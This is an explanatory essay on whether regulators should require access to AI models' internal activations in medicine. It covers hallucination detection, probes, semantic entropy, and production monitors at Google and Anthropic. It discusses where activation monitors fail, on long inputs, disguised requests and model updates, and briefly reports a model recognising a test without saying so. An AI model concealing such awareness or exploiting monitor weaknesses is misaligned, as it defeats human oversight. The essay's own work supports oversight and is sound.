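# Should Regulators Require Access to the Internal Activations of AI Models in High-Stakes Use?

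## What would a rule on access to activations require?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Before writing each piece, it computes long lists of numbers in successive layers, called activations (some researchers call them hidden states). A hospital or bank that uses such a model seldom sees its activations, because it usually rents the model from the vendor (the company that developed and hosts it), sending text over the internet and getting text back.

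Regulators might care about activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text, because they can contain signs of errors that don't show in the finished text. A false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one, but a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can sometimes distinguish them. That gives regulators a reason to require vendors to provide access to activations where mistakes could do serious harm, above all in medicine. But "access to activations" could mean several things, some of which would demand far more of vendors than others.

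### An invented allergy

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. Her records run to several hundred pages, so the hospital's software sends them to a vendor's model for a one-page summary. The summary is good except for one line, which lists a severe penicillin allergy that nothing in the records supports. The doctor on duty has time to read only the summary and prescribes a second-choice antibiotic. Later the line goes into the discharge letter, another hospital's software summarises the letter, and there are now records that appear to support the allergy. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which draws on the judgement of clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, describes how small inaccuracies can persist or pile up as staff reuse summaries.

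Something close to this has happened. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. His record contained a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a set of drugs with doses, and it gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". He had actually gone in with tonsillitis. According to a health service representative, a staff member noticed the mistake but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version.

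The hospital (the deployer, in regulatory language) is in the best position to check the penicillin line, because it holds both the records and the summary. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a well-resourced hospital can do with these. Stanford Medicine built its own system, ChatEHR, to run several companies' models over patient records. It logs response times, token counts, error codes and users' thumbs up or down, and it checks summaries from a 10% sample of sessions for claims that the record does not support. Under its definitions, the penicillin line would be a hallucination (a claim with no basis in the record) if the woman's records don't mention allergies, and an inaccuracy (a claim that contradicts the record) if they state that she has none. All of these checks use text and usage data, and none uses activations.

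The device maker is the company legally responsible for the summarising software, where the law treats that software as a medical device. It chose the model, wrote the instructions sent to it with the records, and receives the complaints. But like the vendor's other customers, it gets only the model's text and, from some vendors, a few probabilities.

The vendor can read every activation because the model runs on its machines, but it does not learn that the woman has no allergy or that the doctor changed the drug. Training a monitor on real clinical errors requires activations and outcomes together, and no single party has both.

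The regulator sees least of all, because it has only the documents that the device maker files and reports of incidents that somebody noticed. The UK's medicines regulator listed Annie as a Class I device, the low-risk category that also covers bandages. It would not hear about the penicillin line unless a doctor or the patient spotted the error and reported it.

### How often models guess

The strongest models still guess a good deal when they do not know something. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, whose current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Health and law are among the subjects. The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out everything a model got right. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

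incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

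The firm's scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 got roughly 65% of all questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right and about 5% wrong, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. Carbon declined to answer far more often. Guessing remains common in some of the best models on the market, which supports requiring access to activations. But Google's figures also suggest that a vendor can greatly reduce guessing without outsiders examining activations, which weakens the case for a requirement.

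The test measures what a model has stored from its training, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains, whereas a model that summarises a patient's records has the facts in front of it. Evidence on summaries is older and more modest. Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary in ChatEHR. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The medical information service epocrates reported on a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital in 2026, in which physicians could use, edit or ignore AI drafts of hospital-course summaries. The researchers concluded that such tools may carry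 "minimal safety risk". An invented allergy is probably rare per sentence, but ChatEHR's users opened 23,000 sessions in its first three months, and at that volume even rare errors occur regularly.

### From text to activations to words

To see what a vendor could expose, it helps to follow the model up to the moment when it writes "penicillin".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through the model's layers. Each layer adjusts the list using information from earlier tokens and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed during training. The adjusted list is the token's activation at that layer. Early layers tend to reflect spelling and grammar, and later ones more of the meaning, though the division is rough.

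After the last layer the model turns the final list into one score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the summary has reached the word "Allergies:". The model might assign a probability of 0.46 to "penicillin", 0.30 to "none", 0.15 to "no" (as in "no known allergies") and the remainder to all other tokens. The software picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one. If it picks "penicillin", the doctor sees that word but not its probability, or that "none" and "no", which mean the same thing here, had a combined probability of 0.45.

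Token probabilities are thus evidence one step behind the text, and activations are a step further back. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, a size found among open models, produces about 655,000 numbers for each token, or nearly 200 million for a summary of 300 tokens. That is too many for a doctor or inspector to read, so someone has to reduce them to a score first, and much of the argument over access is about who should do this.

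### Levels of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed a set of terms from software testing and added "de facto white-box" access, which matters a lot for a rule on access to activations.

| Level | What its holder can do | With the penicillin summary |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Summarise the same records ten times and count how often penicillin appears |
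| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations | See the 0.46, or run a probe on the activations at that word |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy the weights | Alter activations layer by layer and watch whether the allergy disappears |
| White-box | Use the weights, activations and gradients directly, and fine-tune the model | Do all of this on a copy of the model |

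Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each internal number. Fine-tuning a model means training it further. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, training data, code and the results of the vendor's own tests. An auditor can have this with or without the other kinds of access.

A rule could require access to activations without requiring vendors to give away their models. Reading selected activations is only grey-box access, and a vendor can provide activations, or a score computed from them, without sharing its weights. Even de facto white-box access, which, according to Casper and colleagues, permits every technique that full white-box access does, does not let anyone take a copy of the model.

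### Three demands that share a name

The levels specify how deeply someone may inspect a model, but not who may do so or when. A law requiring vendors to "provide access to activations" could create any of three duties.

A rule could let a regulator inspect activations on request. After a report about the penicillin line, officials would ask the vendor for the activations from that one summary, or for a supervised session with the model. The hospital and the device maker would receive nothing directly. The vendor would not have to store 200 million numbers for every summary, because running the same text through the same model yields the same activations, apart from rounding. But the vendor would have to keep the exact version of the model, and someone would have to keep the exact text, which is a patient's medical record. Both would be substantial obligations. Vendors replace their models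 often enough that Shah and colleagues rerun their tests whenever one changes or goes out of service.

A law could instead require an outside audit before the device goes on sale. The auditor would get deep access for a limited period and report to the regulator and the device maker. The auditor could use test records to look for the conditions under which the model invents allergies. Sparse records would be a good place to start, because *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a clinical review, singles them out as a setting for fabricated content. The audit would come too early to catch the mistake in this woman's summary.

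Outside medicine, independent testers already examine new models for dangerous capabilities, but their access is often limited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers often get only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. A medical rule that called for "appropriate" access without defining it would have the same problem.

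The most demanding version is a permanent monitoring hook, a point in the running model from which software reads activations, or scores computed from them, for every summary. The device maker could receive selected activations and build its own monitor. Or the vendor could run the monitor and send a single score, which the hospital's software would turn into a warning beside the penicillin line. The second arrangement exposes much less, but the hospital would have to trust a score that the vendor computes about its own product, so someone independent would still have to test the monitor.

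Of the three, only the hook could have helped the woman with pneumonia on the day. It is also the only one that requires work from the vendor with every use, so the case for it depends heavily on how good the warnings are.

### Measuring a monitor

Sensitivity, the share of real errors that a monitor flags, is one of three measures that recur in the research on such monitors. *CARE* (2026) presents a checker for medical summaries that doesn't need activations. In a test on 46 documents, the checker flagged between 81% and 100% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as hallucinated, depending on the data and the clinician.

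Specificity, the share of correct sentences that the monitor does not flag, is the most important measure when errors are rare. If 150 of 10,000 summary sentences contain a hallucination, close to the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 135 of them but also raises 985 false alarms, so about one warning in eight is real. With 99% specificity and the same sensitivity, false alarms drop to about 99, and more than half of the warnings are real.

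Both figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a warning. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad sentence above a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two monitors with the same AUROC can still perform very differently at the strict thresholds a busy ward would need. A hospital deciding whether to switch on a monitor needs to know how many of those 150 errors it will catch with a number of false alarms that doctors will tolerate.

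## How do monitors work with and without access to a model's internals?

A hospital can check for the invented penicillin allergy in several ways without the vendor's help. For example, it can ask the model how sure it is, or generate the summary again and see whether the allergy reappears. These checks use only text, or text and token probabilities, and they catch a substantial share of errors. Requiring access to activations makes sense only if activations reveal errors that these checks miss, or reveal the same errors at much lower cost.

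### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest monitor is a follow-up question. The hospital's software prompts the model to state whether the patient has a penicillin allergy and to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then shows a warning if the rating is low. But the model bases its answer on the same reading of the records that produced the mistake.

A refinement called P(True) uses token probabilities, so it needs grey-box access. The software shows the model several sampled answers, asks whether the main one is (a) true or (b) false, and records the probability the model gives to "a" rather than its reply. A probability of 0.55 or 0.99 would usually produce the same reply, "true", but only the second suggests much confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested P(True) on 30 combinations of models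 and question sets and got an average AUROC of 0.698. It seemed to do better with larger models. The largest model tested had 70 billion weights, so the figure may well understate what self-rating can do now.

Recent work on misuse detection supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With Claude Fable 5, the ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. It also needs no probe, although Anthropic could train one on any of the model's activations. However,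 these figures measure agreement with another classifier, and they concern misuse by users. The method may work less well for false medical claims, which can look right to the model that wrote them, than for harmful requests, which are visible in the conversation.

### Sampling the answer again

A model chooses tokens partly at random, so it can summarize the same records differently each time. Manakul and colleagues' method, SelfCheckGPT, uses this variation. Wilson and Akrout (2026) explain in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* that the method assumes a model will tend to repeat true statements across samples and vary its invented ones. The hospital could generate ten more summaries and compare each sentence of the first summary with them. If the first summary mentions a penicillin allergy but only four of the ten others do, somebody should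 check the records.

The comparison can be very crude. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later method of this kind, just counts words. It pools the samples with the original answer and estimates the probability of each word t as

p(t) = (count(t) + 1) / (total words + distinct words).

Words that rarely appear in the samples get a low probability, which counts against the answer. The module also groups words with very similar meanings. But "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" contain nearly the same words, so a hospital would want a method that compares whole sentences.

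Repeated sampling is slow and takes a lot of computation, especially when each new summary requires processing several hundred pages again. Wilson and Akrout's detector needs only one answer. They pass that answer through a separate, openly available model, which turns each token into a list of numbers. They fit one set of equations to factual texts and another to hallucinated texts, with both sets predicting each list from the one before. If the second set predicts a new answer's lists better, the detector labels the answer a hallucination. For one benchmark of summaries, they fitted the equations on 2,000 entries and tested them on 8,000.

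The lists of numbers in this method are activations from a model that the hospital could run on its own machines. A hospital can therefore use this method without access to the vendor's activations. It would miss only information that the vendor's model computed while writing but that does not show up in the text.

### From token entropy to semantic entropy

Token probabilities give a more direct measure of uncertainty. Entropy, the standard one, is

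H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where the p_i are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. H is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

In the penicillin summary, the probabilities were 0.46 for "penicillin", 0.30 for "none", 0.15 for "no" and 0.09 for everything else. If everything else counts as one option, the entropy is about 1.22. Merging "none" and "no" lowers it to about 0.93, so nearly a quarter of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

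The problem gets worse with whole sentences, since there are so many ways to phrase one fact. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with it by measuring entropy over meanings, which they called semantic entropy. The software samples several answers to a question and puts two of them in the same group if each one logically implies the other. (Another language model makes that judgement.) It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group:

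P(c) = Σ P(s), over all answers s in group c

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c), over all groups c

If the vendor doesn't provide token probabilities, the software can use the share of answers in each group instead. This "discrete" version needs only black-box access, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose the hospital's software asks the model ten times whether the woman has any drug allergies.

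| Meaning | Typical wordings | Answers | P(c) | −P(c) ln P(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | "Severe penicillin allergy"; "Yes, penicillin" | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| No known allergies | "None recorded"; "No drug allergies" | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | "Sulfa drugs" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.94. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, however they were phrased, and 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. If a hospital set its threshold at 0.5, this question would trigger a warning. Nine answers for penicillin and one for no allergies would give an entropy of 0.33, which would not trigger a warning.

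In the 30 combinations that Farquhar and colleagues tested, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. A simple probe, trained on each model's final activations to predict whether an answer was correct, scored 0.687 and did worse on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on. So a method that uses a model's internals doesn't always beat one that uses only its answers, though this was a basic probe and later ones are better.

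The 0.790 may not hold in a hospital, for two reasons. First, Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that contained the answers, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. A model that summarises a patient's records does have the passages. Second, their main tests had one-sentence answers, while a summary contains many claims. For longer texts, they split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. In a test on 150 claims from 21 biographies, this worked better than asking the model about each claim. But a summary with 30 claims and two questions per claim would need 180 extra answers.

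### Errors that repeat

Now suppose the woman's records do mention a severe penicillin allergy, but it belongs to her mother and appears under family history. The model misreads the entry the same way every time, so all ten of its answers are that she is allergic, and the semantic entropy is zero. "Penicillin" may have a probability of 0.97, and if the hospital asks the model how sure it is, it will probably report high confidence, so none of the output-based measures produces a warning.

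Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It does not address errors that a model makes consistently. For instance, a model may consistently repeat a common misconception from its training data.

The best argument for access to activations is that a probe might catch errors a model makes confidently. A probe learns from examples that people have labelled as right or wrong, so it doesn't need the model to waver. If activations differ in some regular way between correct readings of a record and confident misreadings, a probe can learn the difference. But it can't detect the error if the model processes the mother's allergy exactly as it would process the patient's own. A checker that compares the summary with the records, such as CARE, could still catch that mistake from text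 alone. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether probes catch confident medical errors in practice.

### Building a probe

Whoever builds a probe must first choose a layer. The last layers mostly help pick the next token, so builders often choose a layer between the early and last ones. Google DeepMind's team used a layer from the middle of Gemini, while other researchers have used one about 80% of the way through a model. No rule determines the best layer, so builders usually try several and keep the one that does best on held-out examples.

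The vendor then runs the model on a set of example records and saves the activations at that layer. If the layer has 4,096 numbers per token, each number takes two bytes and the text has 1,000 tokens, the file comes to

4,096 × 2 × 1,000 = 8,192,000 bytes,

or about 8 MB. The text itself takes up about 4,000 bytes. Saving one layer for ChatEHR's first 23,000 sessions would need around 190 GB at this rate, which fits on an ordinary disk. Saving every layer of a large model would take far more, and few monitors need it. Once the probe is running, the vendor doesn't have to save activations at all, because it can compute the score and discard them.

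Labels cost more than storage because clinicians have to read the outputs and mark the errors, and errors are rare. Published probes are trained on anything from a few hundred to a few thousand examples, preferably with plenty of both correct and incorrect outputs. The clinicians who annotated nearly 13,000 sentences for Asgari and colleagues found only about 190 hallucinations. A builder can add artificial errors to the training data, but the probe may then learn to recognise those instead of real ones.

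A summary of 300 tokens has 300 activations at the chosen layer, and the probe has to reduce them to one score. The simplest method is to average them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this kind of probe as

f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f + b)))

Here x_j is the activation at token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The second line turns f into p, a value between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, a statistical method much older than language models. Training finds the w and b that bring p as close as possible to 1 for examples labelled as errors and to 0 for the rest.

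Averaging can hide a small error. Suppose the word "penicillin" contributes a score of 6, the other 299 tokens contribute −2 each, and b is zero. The average is −1.97, which gives p = 0.122. Without the invented allergy, p would have been 0.119. Using only the highest-scoring token gives p = 0.998, but then a single odd token anywhere in the text can set off a false alarm. Builders who want to catch short errors in long documents need a method between the two.

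Two hypothetical monitors check 10,000 outputs, 5% of which are wrong. Their thresholds are set so that both have a specificity of 90%, which means each raises 950 false alarms on the 9,500 correct outputs. The first has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 450 of the 500 errors, misses 50 and produces 1,400 flags. The second has a sensitivity of 70%, so it catches 350, misses 150 and produces 1,300 flags. Staff would barely notice the difference in workload, but the second monitor misses three times as many errors. If the first monitor were a probe and the second were semantic entropy, access to activations would let the hospital catch 100 more errors while reviewing 100 more flags. If semantic entropy were the more sensitive monitor, the hospital would do better without access.

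The last decision is what a flag should trigger. The software could put a warning beside the sentence, have the model rewrite it, send it to a checker that uses more compute, or hold back the summary until a person has looked at it. Many more false alarms are acceptable if each one triggers a second check that uses little compute than if each one interrupts a doctor.

### Google's probes for Gemini

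Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed public account of activation monitoring in a commercial model. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes are designed to detect attempts to carry out cyberattacks in users' requests, not medical errors. The study did not test them on the model's answers, but it shows what it takes to move a probe from the laboratory into a public product.

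Requests for help with an attack are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work. The team collected attack requests labelled by cybersecurity experts, along with harmless questions that sound similar, such as asking how a famous breach happened. They also used ordinary traffic, and conversations that become malicious over several turns. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on long ones made by burying a request in software code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

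The standard designs missed most of the long attacks, because a few suspicious tokens count for very little among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% and 88%.

The team first tried a MultiMax probe, which scores tokens in several ways and keeps only the highest score from each. It nearly eliminated missed attacks in long inputs but produced many false alarms, and one version flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The second remedy, which the team selected for further tests, takes weighted averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A short burst of suspicious text can then stand out, while a single odd token has less influence.

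| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

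In the last column, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real requests are harmless. That is reasonable for Google, but it means a probe can miss almost every long attack and still have an error of only 6%. A hospital would choose other weights, so it should ask for separate figures for false alarms and missed attacks.

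Another way to fix the long-input problem was to train an attention probe directly on long inputs. This cut the weighted error to 2.38%, slightly better than the sliding window, but made training 22 times as expensive. One layer's activations take up 8 MB per thousand tokens, or about 8 GB for a million-token input, and the full training set did not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 designs. The best probe it found had a weighted error of 2.53% after training only on short inputs.

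Google also gave each request to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it was an attack (bottom row of the table). Flash had a lower weighted error than any probe in the table. The difference was larger on attacks that developed over several turns, where Flash missed 14% and the sliding-window probe missed 26%, and on requests disguised as stories, where Flash missed 21% and the probe missed 42%. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the Gemini model being monitored computes the activations anyway.

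Google doesn't have to choose between them. In a cascade, the probe handles the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones on, using two thresholds:

- if the score is at or below the lower threshold, let the request through
- if it is at or above the upper threshold, flag it
- otherwise, ask the language model.

A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash, the expensive classifier, had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and overlap a lot, so there is weaker evidence that the cascade beats Flash than that it comes close for a small fraction of the price.

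Hospital records are long, so a probe that worked on short test notes could well fail on a real patient's chart. Disguised requests matter less here, because a summariser's errors, such as an invented allergy, aren't deliberate attempts to evade the monitor. The cascade looks like the most useful idea for hospitals. A probe could flag the doubtful sentences in each summary, and a slower checker could compare only those with the records. But testing whether a probe can identify doubtful sentences would require new labels made by clinicians.

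### Anthropic's monitors

Anthropic also uses activations to monitor its models in production. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of such monitors, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools are being developed partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less information for anyone who monitors a model by reading that reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

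Unlike a probe, which tests for one thing its builder chose in advance, a tool that translates activations into text can reveal something nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, built from two copies of the model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which pushes the first to include useful information in the description.

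Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs in the activations that the model had recognised a test without saying so. But training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so a description could help to rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. If a hospital's model wrote a plausible but wrong summary, a wrong explanation that also seemed plausible would be worse than no explanation.

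Google and Anthropic already read activations from models in use, so a regulator who asked for a monitoring hook would be asking for technology that has been tried. However, the monitors the companies describe are built to detect misuse and misbehaviour, and a vendor would have to build a separate one for clinical errors.

### When the model changes

A probe that worked last month may not work after the vendor updates the model. For example, if a model's activations had only two numbers and errors raised only the first, the probe would learn to put all its weight on that number. Suppose the vendor then fine-tuned the model, and errors began to raise only the second number. Errors would be as easy to detect from the activations as before, but the probe would miss them because it would still rely on the first number. Its scores would look normal and give no sign of the change.

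*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study trained probes on two small open models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts a model should refuse. It then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again, comparing 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

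Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases with common kinds of fine-tuning, and in 54% when the model was both quantised and fine-tuned. In about one in seven fine-tuning cases, the AUROC dropped below 0.70, which the study counted as a failed monitor. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for prompts the model should refuse were the most robust.

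A probe can miss many more cases even when its AUROC falls only slightly. For the probes that detected high-stakes situations, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 across all updates. But at a strict threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the median share of cases they caught fell by almost 12 percentage points. A hospital that wants few false alarms would use a threshold like that.

More encouragingly, the signal usually survives an update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered most of the lost performance. An easier repair, which realigns the new activations with the old ones and needs no new labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed one. But a device maker that builds its own probe on a vendor's activations has to know when a repair is due, so it needs advance notice of every update and time to test the probe again. If a rule provided access but not notice,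 the device maker's monitor could fail without warning.

Replacing the model altogether is harder. The new one may have 8,192 numbers per token where the old one had 4,096, in which case a list of 4,096 weights can't be applied to it at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, offered a way round this in October 2026. They describe each text by how close it is to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. Both models process the same 300 anchors, for instance, and for each new text the software measures the angle between its activation u and each anchor's activation v:

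angle = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

The result is a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. If two models organise information in similar ways, a text close to anchor 17 in one model should be close to anchor 17 in the other. A probe that uses the angles can then be used on other models without new labels. In their main version, Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one list before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match the layers of one model to those of the other.

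They tested this on models with between 3 billion and 12 billion weights, and chose the best source model for each transfer without using labels from the target model. One task was to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct from its first 128 tokens. An anchored probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.818, and a transferred one had 0.780, which was as good as an ordinary probe trained directly on the target. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the transferred probe kept 88% of the anchored probe's performance above that level. The figure was 85% for safety monitoring and 91% for picking the correct answer to trivia questions. The losses were larger at stricter thresholds. Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones on the updates that Duan had studied.

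Portable probes could also help combine the vendor's activations with the hospital's clinical outcomes. A hospital could train a probe on an open model, using its own labelled records on its own machines. The vendor would process the anchor texts and supply a list of angles for each summary, and neither side would have to hand over its labels or raw activations. This would still be grey-box access, because the vendor has to compute the angles from activations at every layer. Nobody has tried this method with medical records yet.

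Transfer can also fail completely. When Bakker and Louizos moved the maths probe to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, its AUROC fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe missed. A hospital using the transferred probe would have needed labelled answers from the new model to detect the failure.

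## Do internal signals catch medical errors that output-based measures miss?

When researchers tested probes and output-based measures on the same medical answers, the probes usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But none of these tests used a leading commercial model, and on one such model, token probabilities alone have done about as well as good probes do on open models.

### Nine detectors on endoscopy images

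The widest margin comes from endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the gut. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on 366 images. Each image came with 12 questions and expert-checked answers, for 4,392 questions in total.

Nine detectors scored every answer. SelfCheckGPT and a similar method, RadFlag, used only text, comparing each answer with ten more samples. Four simple measures used the token probabilities of a single answer. Semantic entropy and a variant, VASE, used both token probabilities and repeated samples. The ninth, ReXTrust, is a probe that reads activations from the model's middle layer. Lawal and colleagues call it a white-box method, though it needs only grey-box access.

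| Model | Answers counted as wrong | ReXTrust AUROC | Best rival's AUROC | Lead in points | Semantic entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 0.930 | 0.595 (highest token entropy) | 33.5 | 0.393 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3% | 0.905 | 0.763 (SelfCheckGPT) | 14.2 | 0.447 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.0% | 0.799 | 0.563 (average token entropy) | 23.6 | 0.490 |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.1% | 0.904 | 0.809 (least likely token) | 9.5 | 0.578 |
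| Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 0.914 | 0.747 (highest token entropy) | 16.7 | 0.529 |

ReXTrust had the highest AUROC on all five models, with an average lead of 0.195. Semantic entropy's AUROC was below 0.5 on three models, so it tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. This is probably because the answers were too short for samples to differ much. Lingshu-32B's answers averaged about three words.

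The lead was smallest on MedGemma-27B, where a simple measure reached 0.81. It takes the probability of the least likely token in the answer and treats a low value as a warning. If a vendor already returns token probabilities, a hospital could use this measure without access to anything else.

That result may not carry over to other images. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested eight measures based on outputs or token probabilities on 12 vision-language models, using 1,680 questions about eight kinds of medical image, including endoscopy, CT scans and X-rays. On MedGemma-27B, essentially the same least-likely-token measure had an AUROC of only 0.55. Across all models and measures, AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 and tended to be lowest where the models were least accurate. A hospital therefore can't assume that a measure will work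 just because it worked on the same model elsewhere.

### Wrong answers that models repeat

Output-based measures have most trouble with errors that a model repeats, like the mother's allergy that the summariser kept attributing to the patient. Lawal and colleagues give an example from Lingshu-32B. The image showed the cecum, the pouch where the colon begins, and the model answered "Colon" in 8 of 10 samples and "Cecum" in only 2. SelfCheckGPT gave the wrong answer a score of 0.105, on a scale where 0 means that no sample contradicts it and 1 means that all of them do. The answer therefore looked safe. Its semantic entropy works out at about 0.50, right at the threshold in the earlier hospital example. (As errors go this one is mild, although a doctor does need to know whether the camera has reached the cecum.)

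Lawal and colleagues found that wrong answers on which at least 80% of samples agreed made up 8.9% of all wrong answers. The share was higher for Lingshu-32B (20.4%) and MedGemma-4B (15.3%).

These shares limit how much of ReXTrust's lead the repeated errors can explain. AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so a group that makes up 15.3% of them can account for at most 15.3 points of the lead. On MedGemma-4B, more than half of the 33.5-point lead must therefore come from errors the model did not repeat as consistently. On Lingshu-32B, repeated errors could explain the whole lead. Lawal and colleagues don't report how many repeated errors ReXTrust caught. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the probe detects more errors overall, but weaker evidence that it detects the confident ones.

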